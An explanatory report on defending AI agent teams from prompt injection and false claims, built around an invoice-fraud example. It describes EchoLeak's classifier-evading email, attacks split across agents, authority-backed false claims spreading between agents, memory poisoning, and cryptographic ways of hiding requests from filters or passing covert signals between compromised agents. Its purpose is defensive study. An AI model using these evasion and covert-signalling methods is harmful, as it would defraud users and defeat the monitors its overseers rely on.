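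Later in August, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four out of five runs in each set-up (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). He described these as small samples.

Rehberger's three successes in five runs don't contradict the earlier result of zero in 720, because his attack wasn't among those tested. The 72 scenarios tested whether the agent would follow planted instructions. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Five runs are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to estimate how often, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

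### What an owner can conclude from a score

Testers can prove that a defence can fail by finding one attack that works, but if their attacks don't work, others still might. Nasr and colleagues say the most an evaluation can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result is stronger evidence for the defence the harder the testers tried to break it.

If a screen has a low static score, the owner of the payment office can reasonably expect it to stop most attacks like those in the test. This has some value because many malicious emails are copies that a thief sends to thousands of companies. But the owner can't use the score to estimate the chance of stopping a thief who targets this company, or even to rank two screens, because Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero scores were often among the easiest to break.

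An adaptive score is more informative for the owner, but it can overstate the danger, because the thief can't run the payment office 200 times or see the screen's confidence score, and may learn only that no money arrived. But if the company uses a filter that anyone can download and a model that anyone can rent, the thief can build a similar system and practise on it in private. The replay results suggest that an attack that works on the copy has a good chance of working on the original. An owner who relies on common components should give more weight to the adaptive score.

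Either way, the owner should plan for some malicious messages to get through, and decide how much damage one could do. If a screen misses 4.2% of attacks, about two in every fifty will probably reach the agents. Code that compares the account number on each payment with the supplier list will reject the thief's account however many messages the screen misses, provided the agents can't edit the list.

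## Why does plausible malicious content pass?

Message B, the false notice of new bank details, contains no instruction for a screen to detect. If the supplier really had moved to that account, it could have sent the same email, and nothing in the text shows who owns the account.

### The limit on a message-only screen

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on any screen in this position. Let $P$ be the distribution of harmless messages and $Q$ the distribution of malicious ones. Every screen flags some set $A$ of messages, so its false-positive rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$.

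The total variation distance, as *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it, is the largest gap that any set can produce:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The screen's own set can't produce a larger gap than the largest one, so

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \leq \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

Flagging partly at random doesn't help, because a random screen is an average of fixed ones.

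Suppose 30% of false bank notices and 20% of genuine ones say the matter is urgent, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. The distance between them is 10 percentage points. A screen that flags every urgent notice catches 30% of the false ones and stops 20% of the genuine ones. If the company will accept a false-positive rate of only 2%, the upper limit on the detection rate is 12%, which is the 2% plus the 10-point distance. The best achievable rate is only 3%, because the screen can flag only one in ten urgent notices.

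A careful thief copies a genuine notice and changes only the account number. The distance between genuine and false notices is then close to zero, so any screen flags about the same share of each.

### What the limit assumes

The result depends on which messages are compared. A false notice of new bank details can look just like a genuine one, but notices of this kind are unusual among all emails, so a screen can flag them by topic alone. If one harmless email in 500 announces a change of bank, a rule that flags every such email catches all messages like Message B with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. At the payment office's 10,000 emails a month, that's about 20 genuine notices to check. So a screen can be useful without judging whether a notice is true, as long as someone or something else does.

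The limit also assumes that the attacker can imitate harmless messages well. Many attackers can't, and their messages differ from harmless ones in ways the screen can use. Hu and Wang don't estimate the distance for real traffic, so their proof doesn't show how often attackers get it near zero.

If a screen falls far short of the limit, a better model would help. But limited computing power can also be a barrier. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that when an attacker and a suitably modified model share a secret key, the attacker can write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can reject.

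Giving the screen information from outside the message can raise the distance and never lowers it. For example, the supplier's reply to a phone call can raise it because the reply depends on whether the notice is true. No computation on the message's text alone can increase the distance, and that includes a second model's opinion of Message B.

### False facts, claimed approvals and harmless pieces

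Message B is the simplest case, a false fact. The truth about the supplier's account lies outside the company.

A claim of approval is different because the company can verify it from its own records. Code can check a claim that the finance manager has already approved a payment by looking for the approval in a record that the agents can't edit. The danger is that agents accept the claim without checking that record.

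Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how much such claims help an attacker. They put one false statement, for instance about which data source to use, into the messages of a team of agents and counted how often it ended up in the team's final result. They tested the statement on its own, backed by a claim of company policy or an administrator's approval, and presented as an urgent security fix. On its own, the statement rarely worked, though it succeeded 46.7% of the time in one set-up. With the claim of authority, it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time on five of six agent frameworks and 32% to 52% on the sixth.

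That seems to conflict with the test by Safin and colleagues, in which a forged approval made the reviewing agent more suspicious. The agents' jobs may explain the difference. The Validator that Safin and colleagues tested had to decide whether a task deserved approval, while most of the agents that Xie and colleagues tested were trying to finish a piece of work. A model can also infer an approval that nobody claimed, as Anthropic found with its auto mode classifier.

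In the last case, several messages or steps are each reasonable but do harm together. One email might update a supplier's phone number, and another, three weeks later, might announce new bank details. A clerk who calls the number on file to confirm the change then reaches the thief. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates this kind of harm from harm that is visible in a single message. It notes that an attacker can spread the parts over time, send them to different tools and agents, and mix in unrelated harmless requests.

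*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why filters can miss malicious content. A user can ask a model for permissible pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something the developer would prohibit. A filter that judges each output separately can judge them all correctly and still fail to prevent this, unless it restricts the model so severely that it is much less useful. The paper recommends treating this as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

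Hu and Wang tested the idea on teams of agents. In their main attack, three agents each contributed a piece of an ordinary-looking report, and the pieces together formed a program that leaked data. They kept the finished program the same and varied how much evidence of it each piece contained.

They measured detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious item a higher score than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for the injection detector that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark, and for a check on how the pieces fit together:

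| What the attacker did | What the check examined | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Split the attack but left clues in the pieces | Each piece | 0.82–0.84 |
| Made each piece look harmless | Each piece | About 0.50 |
| Made each piece look harmless | The pieces joined into one text | About 0.50 |
| Made each piece look harmless | Whether the pieces form a single object | 1.00 |

Splitting an attack therefore hid it from the detector only when no piece looked unusual. Giving the detector all the pieces at once didn't help, because it wasn't designed to look for connections between them.

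In full runs with four open models, the attack succeeded 58% to 100% of the time, whether or not a monitor checked each step. A gate that reconstructed the program before the program ran stopped all 50 attempts on each model. Hu and Wang had supplied the gate with the attacker's method of encoding the pieces, so they present its perfect score as an upper limit on what a defence could achieve. The experiments also concern pieces of code, which form a recognisable program when assembled, unlike two emails that together set up a fraud. Hu and Wang leave harms like that fraud outside their main claim.

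### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that plausible wording can defeat a screen in a widely used product. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails, files and chats. An attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow its instructions and put confidential data into its answer in a form that sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

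Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) says the EchoLeak email got past the classifier because it read as instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)". Most office emails ask people to do things, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one would probably have stopped many ordinary requests.

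*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack needed more than its wording to succeed. It also had to get past a filter on links and a restriction on which sites the employee's browser could contact. Both relied on fixed rules that had gaps. Fixed rules block only what they cover, but a gap in them is easier to fix than a classifier's difficulty with ordinary language.

Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published details on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim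 Labs' *EchoLeak* says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack can work on a real product, but not that criminals were using one.

The changes that Reddy and Gujral attribute to Microsoft limit what malicious text can do. Copilot now removes certain links and images from outside content, and customers can reportedly keep it from using outside emails at all. In a general account of its defences published in July, Microsoft (2025) says it limits which data the assistant can reach, uses fixed rules to block known ways of leaking data, and asks for the user's consent to some risky actions, rather than relying on blocking every injection. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw in Copilot that could have revealed information, and said it had already fixed it.

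Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that an email from outside the company directed the model to the company's confidential data. A rule against this would rely on the data's labels, so polite wording in the email wouldn't affect it. Ravia's company has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells guardrails against this kind of attack, but Reddy and Gujral also recommend controlling access by where content came from.

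### Evidence the sender doesn't control

For Message B, the most useful evidence is an answer from the real supplier. Suppose a clerk phones the supplier on a number the company already had. To use invented figures, suppose also that the supplier denies the change in 95% of the false cases and mistakenly denies it in 2% of the genuine ones. The gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate would then be 93 percentage points, however well the thief had written the email.

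The call works only if the thief doesn't control who answers. If the company replies to the email, calls a phone number printed in it, or checks a web page it links to, the answer comes from the sender. Agents can make the same mistake less obviously. If the orchestrator asks the reader to confirm the new account number, the reader will probably reread Message B and confirm it. The two-email fraud will also still work unless the company confirms any change to a supplier's phone number by calling the old number.

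The same principle applies to agents' messages, but the receiver needs good evidence of its own. Li and colleagues' detector compared claims with what the receiver knew from other sources. It prevented only about a third of attacks, even when it covered every channel.

Some false claims will still pass, so the company can limit what an unconfirmed claim can trigger. It might cap the first payment to any new account at £500 and hold the rest until the clerk has reached the supplier. A false notice that fools every agent would then cost at most £500 before the call. Microsoft similarly advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed, give agents few and short-lived permissions, and verify risky actions with the user. A limit on the final action also covers an attack that arrives in pieces, if the pieces lead to that action.

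### How a false claim spreads

Checking a claim against evidence becomes harder once several agents have repeated it. Xie and colleagues modelled the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on a particular false claim in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

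The product runs over the agents whose messages $i$ reads. $\beta$ is the chance that one agent passes the claim to another, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it.

From this, Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign that a claim is about to spread, $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the connections feed back into each other. It is zero for a one-way chain, because nothing loops back, so the rule predicts that a claim can't spread widely there. But in their five-agent chain, a harmless tracer codeword reached 92% of the agents, because each one passed it to the next. They call the rule a heuristic, and a company with a chain like the payment office's shouldn't rely on it.

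They then planted an outdated notice about a data source in teams built on six frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh with one shared conversation. The notice reached every agent's output on five frameworks and 89.2% of agents' outputs on LangChain, although some of the teams included reviewers. It spread one agent at a time in chains and much faster in stars and meshes.

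In those tests, the team wrote the notice into the first agent's instructions, which an outsider sending emails couldn't do. The starting point also made a large difference in the star networks. A claim that began with LangGraph's central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of them. For CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The central agent in a star is therefore a good place to check claims, because most of them spread only if it accepts them.

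### The lineage graph

Xie and colleagues' defence intercepts each message between agents and treats every new claim in it as untrusted. It uses a lineage graph to record each claim's source and time, and which other claims support or contradict it. A claim counts as confirmed only if it follows from confirmed claims or a verification step has found it true.

For each message, it does the following:

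1. A language model splits the message into atomic claims, which are the smallest statements that someone could check separately.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the confirmed part of the graph. It marks the claim green if it follows from confirmed claims, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if neither is true.
3. A policy decides what to do with yellow claims. Speed, the fastest setting, passes them on with a tag saying that they are uncertain. Balanced verifies those from influential agents, such as one that combines the others' results. Strict verifies them all, by retrieving evidence and having a model judge it.
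4. If any claim is red, the software holds the message and returns it to the sending agent with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claims that are still red and sends the rest.

If the confirmed record includes the supplier list, the number in Message B is red, but a genuine new number is also red until someone confirms it.

The team tested this on one framework of each shape, using MetaGPT for the chain, AutoGen for the mesh and LangGraph for the star. They compared it with agents that review their own messages, with AGrail, which checks whole messages, and with a control-flow guard, which checks the order in which agents act. The figures below are averages over the two disguised attacks. They leave out the plain false statement, which usually fails without any defence:

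| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 6% | 6% |
| AGrail | 69% | 1% |
| Control-flow guard | 68% | 2% |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 86% | 84% |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 90% | 89% |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 93% | 91% |

AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the false claim out by preventing the team from finishing. The lineage graph did much better because it could remove one claim and keep the rest of the message.

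Xie and colleagues report preventing a corrupted outcome in at least 89% of runs, but that average includes the plain attacks. When the attack claimed authority in the star, Speed kept only 58.3% of results clean. When it posed as a security fix in the star, all three settings scored 76.7%, so the extra verification in Strict made no difference there. Across all attacks, Strict used about 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds for each usable clean result, compared with 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds for Speed.

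In tests that removed parts of the defence, detection was nearly useless without enforcement. When the software still checked claims but no longer held back messages or removed anything, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. When it treated each message as a whole instead of splitting it into claims, 40.0% stayed clean, with large variation between runs.

Speed's good results are surprising because it never looks for outside evidence about a yellow claim. The false claims in these tests probably contradicted something already on record, such as the data source named in the task, which would make them fairly easy to catch. The researchers built the knowledge base that served as evidence for verification, so it may have suited the tasks better than a company's own records would. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, tamper with tools or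 poison memory over a long period.

### When the evidence is missing, false or repeated

A new supplier has no account number on file, so verification can neither confirm nor contradict the number in its first invoice. Even under Strict, an unresolved claim is tagged and sent to the next agent. The payer then has a plausible number and a warning, which leaves it about as well off as it would be without verification. Code could block payment to any unconfirmed account, but then no new supplier gets paid until someone finds independent evidence, such as a contract signed in person. If there is none, the company can only limit or decline the first payment.

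The evidence used to check a message can also be false. Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who asks an AI assistant to compare suppliers of computing services and receives a detailed recommendation for one of them. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a "summarise" button on a blog post, which secretly altered the assistant's memory to favour that supplier. Checking the recommendation against that memory would therefore confirm it.

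A lineage graph has the same weakness, and one mistake can make later ones more likely. Once a false claim is recorded as confirmed, the software marks restatements of it green and true claims that contradict it red. If the thief's account number got into the confirmed record, the software would hold back a message with the supplier's real number. In a small test, the comparison model mistakenly marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green, which is consistent with one error in 44. That's a good rate for a single message, but a busy team of agents might produce hundreds of claims a day.

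Repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is. In AutoGen's group conversation, the model fitted to real attacks gives a 36% chance that one agent passes a false claim to another in a single step. If three colleagues state the claim, the chance of adoption becomes

$$1-(1-0.363)^3 \approx 74\%$$

In the payment office, the reader, the analyst and the orchestrator could each report the new account number after getting it from the same email. The payer would then seem to have three sources, though the number came only from the thief. If the system records each claim's history, code can trace all three reports to Message B and count them as one source. But if the orchestrator restates the number as its own conclusion and the software fails to link it to the earlier reports, the payer will seem to have a second source.

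## Why does content in an unrecognised form pass?

Message B, the false notice of new bank details, can pass a screen that interprets every word of it correctly. Other messages pass because the receiving agent can interpret them and the screen can't. Suppose Message A, the open order to pay, arrives in a language that the agent's model handles well and the mailbox screen handles poorly. The screen detects no instruction, but the agent reads the message as an order to pay an invoice at once.

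A screen judges a message by its own interpretation, and the receiving agent then interprets the message again. If the two interpretations differ, the screen has in effect approved a different message from the one the agent reads.

### Detectors and destinations

Network engineers had this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system watches the packets (small blocks of data) travelling to other computers and looks for signs of an attack. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that the usual way of doing this was fundamentally flawed, partly because the traffic doesn't contain enough information to predict what the destination will do with it. Two computers can treat the same odd packet differently.

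*IDS Evasion Part I* (2011), a guide for new analysts, explains the two ways the guess can be wrong. In an evasion, the detector rejects a packet that the destination accepts, so it misses part of the message. In an insertion, the detector accepts a packet that the destination rejects, so it reads extra data. Extra data can also hide an attack, because a known pattern no longer matches if there is other data in the middle of it.

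A mailbox screen that reads only the body of an email misses anything the agent finds in an attachment. A screen might also read harmless text that the agent never receives, which could make the email look safer than it is.

The second flaw was that the detector only observes traffic, so if the detector stops working, traffic continues unchecked. Ptacek and Newsham called this "fail-open". A boundary screen can hold a message until the check is finished, but some designs still fail open. MAS-Guard, for example, delivers a message if its checks don't finish by their deadline.

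Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, approached the problem through the mathematics of languages. A program that accepts input uses a parser to work out how the parts fit together. The parser produces a tree, like a diagram of a sentence's grammar. In what they call a parse tree differential attack, an attacker gives two parsers the same input and looks for differences between the trees.

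Whether a developer can prove that two parsers accept the same inputs depends on how complicated the input language is. A known procedure always gives the answer for deterministic context-free languages, a fairly simple class, but no procedure can work in every case for more complicated classes. Sassaman and colleagues therefore proposed keeping input formats simple enough for the proof to be possible. Ordinary English has no exact grammar of this kind, and language models don't read by applying one. Testing a screen and an agent on many emails can't prove that they will read every email the same way.

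### Where the two readings differ

Many agents can read more forms of content than the screens in front of them. The mismatches fall into a few classes:

- **Languages:** A screen trained mainly on English may miss an instruction in a language that the agent reads easily.
- **Character representations:** Computers can store text that looks the same to a person as different sequences of codes. A scanner that compares codes may find no match where a language model still recovers the meaning.
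- **Images:** A screen that handles only text can't check words in a picture.
- **Files:** A document can contain visible text, comments and information about the file itself. The screen's software and the agent's software may extract different parts.
- **Shared conventions:** Two agents may use an abbreviation or a code that the screen doesn't know. It may have developed through ordinary work, or an attacker who has compromised both agents may have supplied it.

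The program that Hu and Wang split among several agents exploited the last kind of gap. It got past the ordinary detector, which couldn't recognise the attacker's encoding, and was stopped by a gate that could.

An overall detection rate can hide such a gap. Suppose 95% of the malicious messages in a test are in forms the screen can read, and it catches 90% of those and none of the rest. The overall rate of 85.5% looks respectable, but the screen will never catch an attacker who uses only the forms it can't read. The payment office therefore needs a separate rate for each language and file type that the reader can open.

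The gap can also widen without any change to the screen. If the company moves the reading agent to a newer model that understands more languages, the agent can then read some content that the screen still can't.

### A screen much weaker than the model

Companies often screen messages with a small model because running a large model twice is expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and three co-authors, shows that such a screen can miss harmful prompts however it is trained. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

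The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The puzzle consists of a starting number $r$ and a number $n$, which is the product of two secret primes. Its solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

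The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With $n = 5 \times 11 = 55$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Dividing 1,024 by $(5-1)(11-1) = 40$ leaves a remainder of 24, and $2^{24}$ and $2^{1024}$ both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. With realistic numbers, the slow method might take a billion squarings and the shortcut a few thousand multiplications.

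Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful request in roughly this way:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the request with a key derived from the solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices of words. The attacker runs this program but uses the string in place of the random choices, so the result reads like an ordinary harmless prompt.
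3. The target model works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter could recover the string too, but the string would look random, and the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If a fast filter could tell these prompts from harmless ones, it could also tell the string from random bits, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. The theorem applies only if the filter's running time grows more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover a filter that is only slightly faster than the model.

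The result is much less informative about ordinary attacks. The target model looks for hidden puzzles only because Ball and colleagues built it that way. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered theoretical. They prove that such a model can exist, not that the payment office's reader is one. The theorem also doesn't predict how often a small classifier will miss Message A, whose instruction isn't hidden.

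The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that can run as long as the model, because that filter could solve the puzzle. Two further theorems cover these stronger filters, but they assume the model cooperates with the attacker, using either a secret key they share or a public key whose matching private key only the model holds. That is closer to two compromised agents with a private code than to a stranger's email. A larger filter wouldn't reliably help against such a pair. It might help against ordinary attacks, but how much can't be determined from these theorems.

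Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. The limit covers only edits that a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in the wording) would survive, so it doesn't apply to a filter that discards the wording entirely.

### Convert first, then check

A company can reduce the mismatch by having the screen and the agent read the same thing. Code can convert every message to one standard form, then check and deliver the converted copy. The payment office might extract the text from each attachment, replace unusual characters with their ordinary equivalents, and translate everything into English.

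The reader must then receive the converted copy. If it receives the original email, or opens the attachment again later, the screen has checked a different document from the one the reader uses. The conversion can also go wrong, because the translator has to interpret the text too. If the translator is a language model, it might follow an instruction in the text it is translating.

Government networks have long handled files this way. The NCSC, the UK centre that published the post by David C, developed a design pattern for importing information from an untrusted source without also importing malware. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a company that sells file-cleaning software, summarises the pattern in three parts:

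1. Transform complex formats, such as office documents, into simple ones that are easy to verify.
2. Verify both the syntax and the meaning of the simple version.
3. Prevent active code, such as macros, from running on the destination system.

Separating the converter from the verifier is useful because the converter has to open the complex file, and the file might take control of the converter. The verifier only has to read the simple format, so it can be small enough for developers to check thoroughly. Even if an attacker controls the converter, it can deliver only what the verifier accepts.

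The NCSC is replacing this pattern. By late May 2026 it had published new guidance on moving data between areas with different levels of trust. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) describes the guidance as having six design principles, with template patterns to come. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new patterns will gradually replace the original import and export patterns. The basic idea seems to survive, because the new guidance still describes a sequence of steps that builds confidence in data as it moves. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes the approach as more than a single appliance between two networks.

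### Reject what the parser can't read

Some content, such as an encrypted file or a very faint scan, can't be converted into a form the screen can read. The safe response is to reject it or send it to a person, because an attacker can easily get past a screen that delivers whatever it can't read. Programs that process structured data should likewise have a written description of valid input and check the whole message against it before acting on any part.

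New Zealand's GCSB (2025), a government security agency, requires agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering systems classified Confidential or above. Blocking the whole category avoids having to decide which programs are malicious. David C warns against the opposite approach, a list of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

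Rejection creates work, however. If 3% of the payment office's 10,000 monthly emails fail to convert, and a clerk spends five minutes on each failure, the clerk spends 25 hours a month on them. The written description can also be wrong. If it omits the style of invoice number that one supplier uses, the parser will reject every invoice from that supplier.

### Rebuild the message from permitted fields

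Message A is still an order to pay after the software converts it to plain English and parses it correctly. A stricter method forwards none of the sender's text. The software extracts the values it needs, builds a new message from them and discards the rest.

Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, a vendor's blog post, applies the idea to a factory where an AI system sends settings to the machinery. The AI would specify a point within the safe temperature range, such as 73% of the way up, instead of requesting 352 °C. The format therefore cannot express an unsafe temperature.

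Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a version for conversations between agents. A user's assistant plans a trip, looks for a home or compares insurance by talking to an outside company's agent, which may be hostile. Each incoming message goes through three stages:

1. A language model uses the message to fill in a form. Most fields accept only values from a fixed list or a particular type, such as a number or a date. The form has no field for general remarks.
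2. Ordinary code checks every field and removes anything the form doesn't allow.
3. Code replaces any remaining free text, such as a hotel's name, with an identifier like "hotel_3". It restores the real name when the assistant replies to the outside agent.

If an attacker puts an instruction in a hotel's name, the assistant sees only the identifier. The forms had between 112 and 217 fields, depending on the domain. A model designed them using only harmless conversations, because learning from attacks might have added fields that only an attacker would want.

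A second firewall limits what the assistant can give away. For instance, it reduces the user's home address to "departing from the Paris area" before the assistant sees it. This firewall never receives the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent can't persuade it to reveal more.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on 864 attacks. Security attacks tried to manipulate the assistant's choices or actions, and privacy attacks tried to extract personal data. These are the attack success rates for travel planning:

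| Model | Security, no firewall | Security, both firewalls | Privacy, no firewall | Privacy, both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.32% | 3.26% | 88.51% | 7.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.58% | 2.33% | 67.16% | 9.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.95% | 1.15% | 27.56% | 8.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.35% | 1.10% | 55.77% | 7.25% |

Most of the improvement in security came from the form. With GPT-5, the form alone cut the success rate of security attacks to 1.09%. The rate with both firewalls was slightly higher, at 3.26%, but the difference is probably chance, since the two rates would match one and three successes in 92 attacks. The form alone also cut the success rate of privacy attacks, to 20.67%, partly because it had no field for requests such as those for the user's prescriptions.

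The assistants mostly did their tasks as well as before or better, but the share of the user's requirements that Gemini 2.5 Pro covered fell from about 90% to 87%. The same model played the assistant and the attacker in each test, so the results don't show what happens when a stronger model attacks a weaker one. All four models are now old.

The code in the second stage catches the first stage's errors when they produce values the form doesn't allow. If a hostile message persuades the converting model to enter a wrong price within the permitted range, the code will accept it. The security of the design therefore depends partly on the first stage being correct, although Abdelnabi and colleagues say the second stage's checks make this unnecessary.

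In about three-quarters of the remaining security failures, the outside agent proposed products that the user didn't need, mostly in insurance, and these were valid entries on the form. In the other quarter, the assistant made a mistake without outside influence. Abdelnabi and colleagues also warn that a fabricated offer may be harder to doubt once the pushy language around it is gone. Safin and colleagues saw something similar when their Observer removed a forged approval and the Validator became less suspicious.

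### How much fits in 32 bits

Suppose the payment office rebuilds each of the reader's reports from three fields. The first identifies one of 200 suppliers. The second is an amount from 1p to £100,000, which has ten million possible values. The third is a yes or no to whether the supplier says it has delivered the goods. The number of bits that a report can carry is

$$\log_2(200 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \times 2) = \log_2(4 \times 10^9) \approx 31.9$$

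A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Plain text usually takes eight bits per character, so 32 bits can hold four characters. With very good compression, a 500-character paragraph might take about 500 bits, which would still take 16 reports to send.

The wording of Message A therefore can't reach the other agents in any language or file format. The construction in the proof by Ball and colleagues can't either, because it needs room for a puzzle, and a secure $n$ alone would take about 2,000 bits. Message B fails because the report has no field for an account number, and the payer uses the one on the supplier list. But a false "yes" still passes, because the code checks only the form of an answer, not whether it is true.

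The calculation also assumes that the agents haven't agreed on a code in advance. If an attacker has already compromised the payer, one unusual amount could signal it to carry out an order it received earlier. Several reports together can also carry a longer message than one report can. With 300 reports a month, the channel could carry up to 9,600 bits, or about 1,200 characters of plain text, to an agent that knew how to reassemble it.

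The company can narrow the channel further by checking the values against its own records. If each report has to match one of 50 open purchase orders, with a yes or no about delivery, there are only 100 possible reports, so each one carries less than seven bits. The forms that Abdelnabi and colleagues used are much larger. If every field is optional, the choice of which fields to fill in could by itself carry 112 bits on the shortest form. A compromised assistant might look for a message in that choice, though an honest one wouldn't.

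### What the form leaves out

A fixed form works badly when a supplier has to report something unexpected, such as that half of the goods arrived broken or that a new invoice replaces an old one. If the reader forces such an email into the three fields, the company could pay in full for broken goods or pay the same bill twice.

Adding a "notes" field would reopen the channel, because a 200-character note holds up to 1,600 bits, 50 times as much as the rest of the report. A safer change is to allow "other" in the third field, as well as yes or no, and have code send the original email to a clerk in that case. This raises the capacity only to about 32.5 bits, and no other agent has to read the supplier's text.

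Each type of work also needs its own form. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the method suits areas such as travel and insurance, where a list of fields can cover most of what people need to say. In programming or open-ended research, much of the useful content is free text, and replacing it with identifiers would hide what the agent needs to read. The Dual LLM pattern is more flexible there because a quarantined model can work on the text, but any free text it produces remains untrusted.

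Converting a message to the form takes one extra call to a language model, and the code that checks the fields takes less than a millisecond. Designing the form is harder, because Abdelnabi and colleagues learned theirs from sample conversations, and a company may not have good ones. In a small retest with only a quarter of the samples, one of 12 security attacks succeeded, where none had before. They recommend testing the rules on new conversations and having people correct them over time. The payment office could sensibly start with the reader's invoice reports, because most invoices contain the same few facts and a mistake in the reports can lead to a payment.
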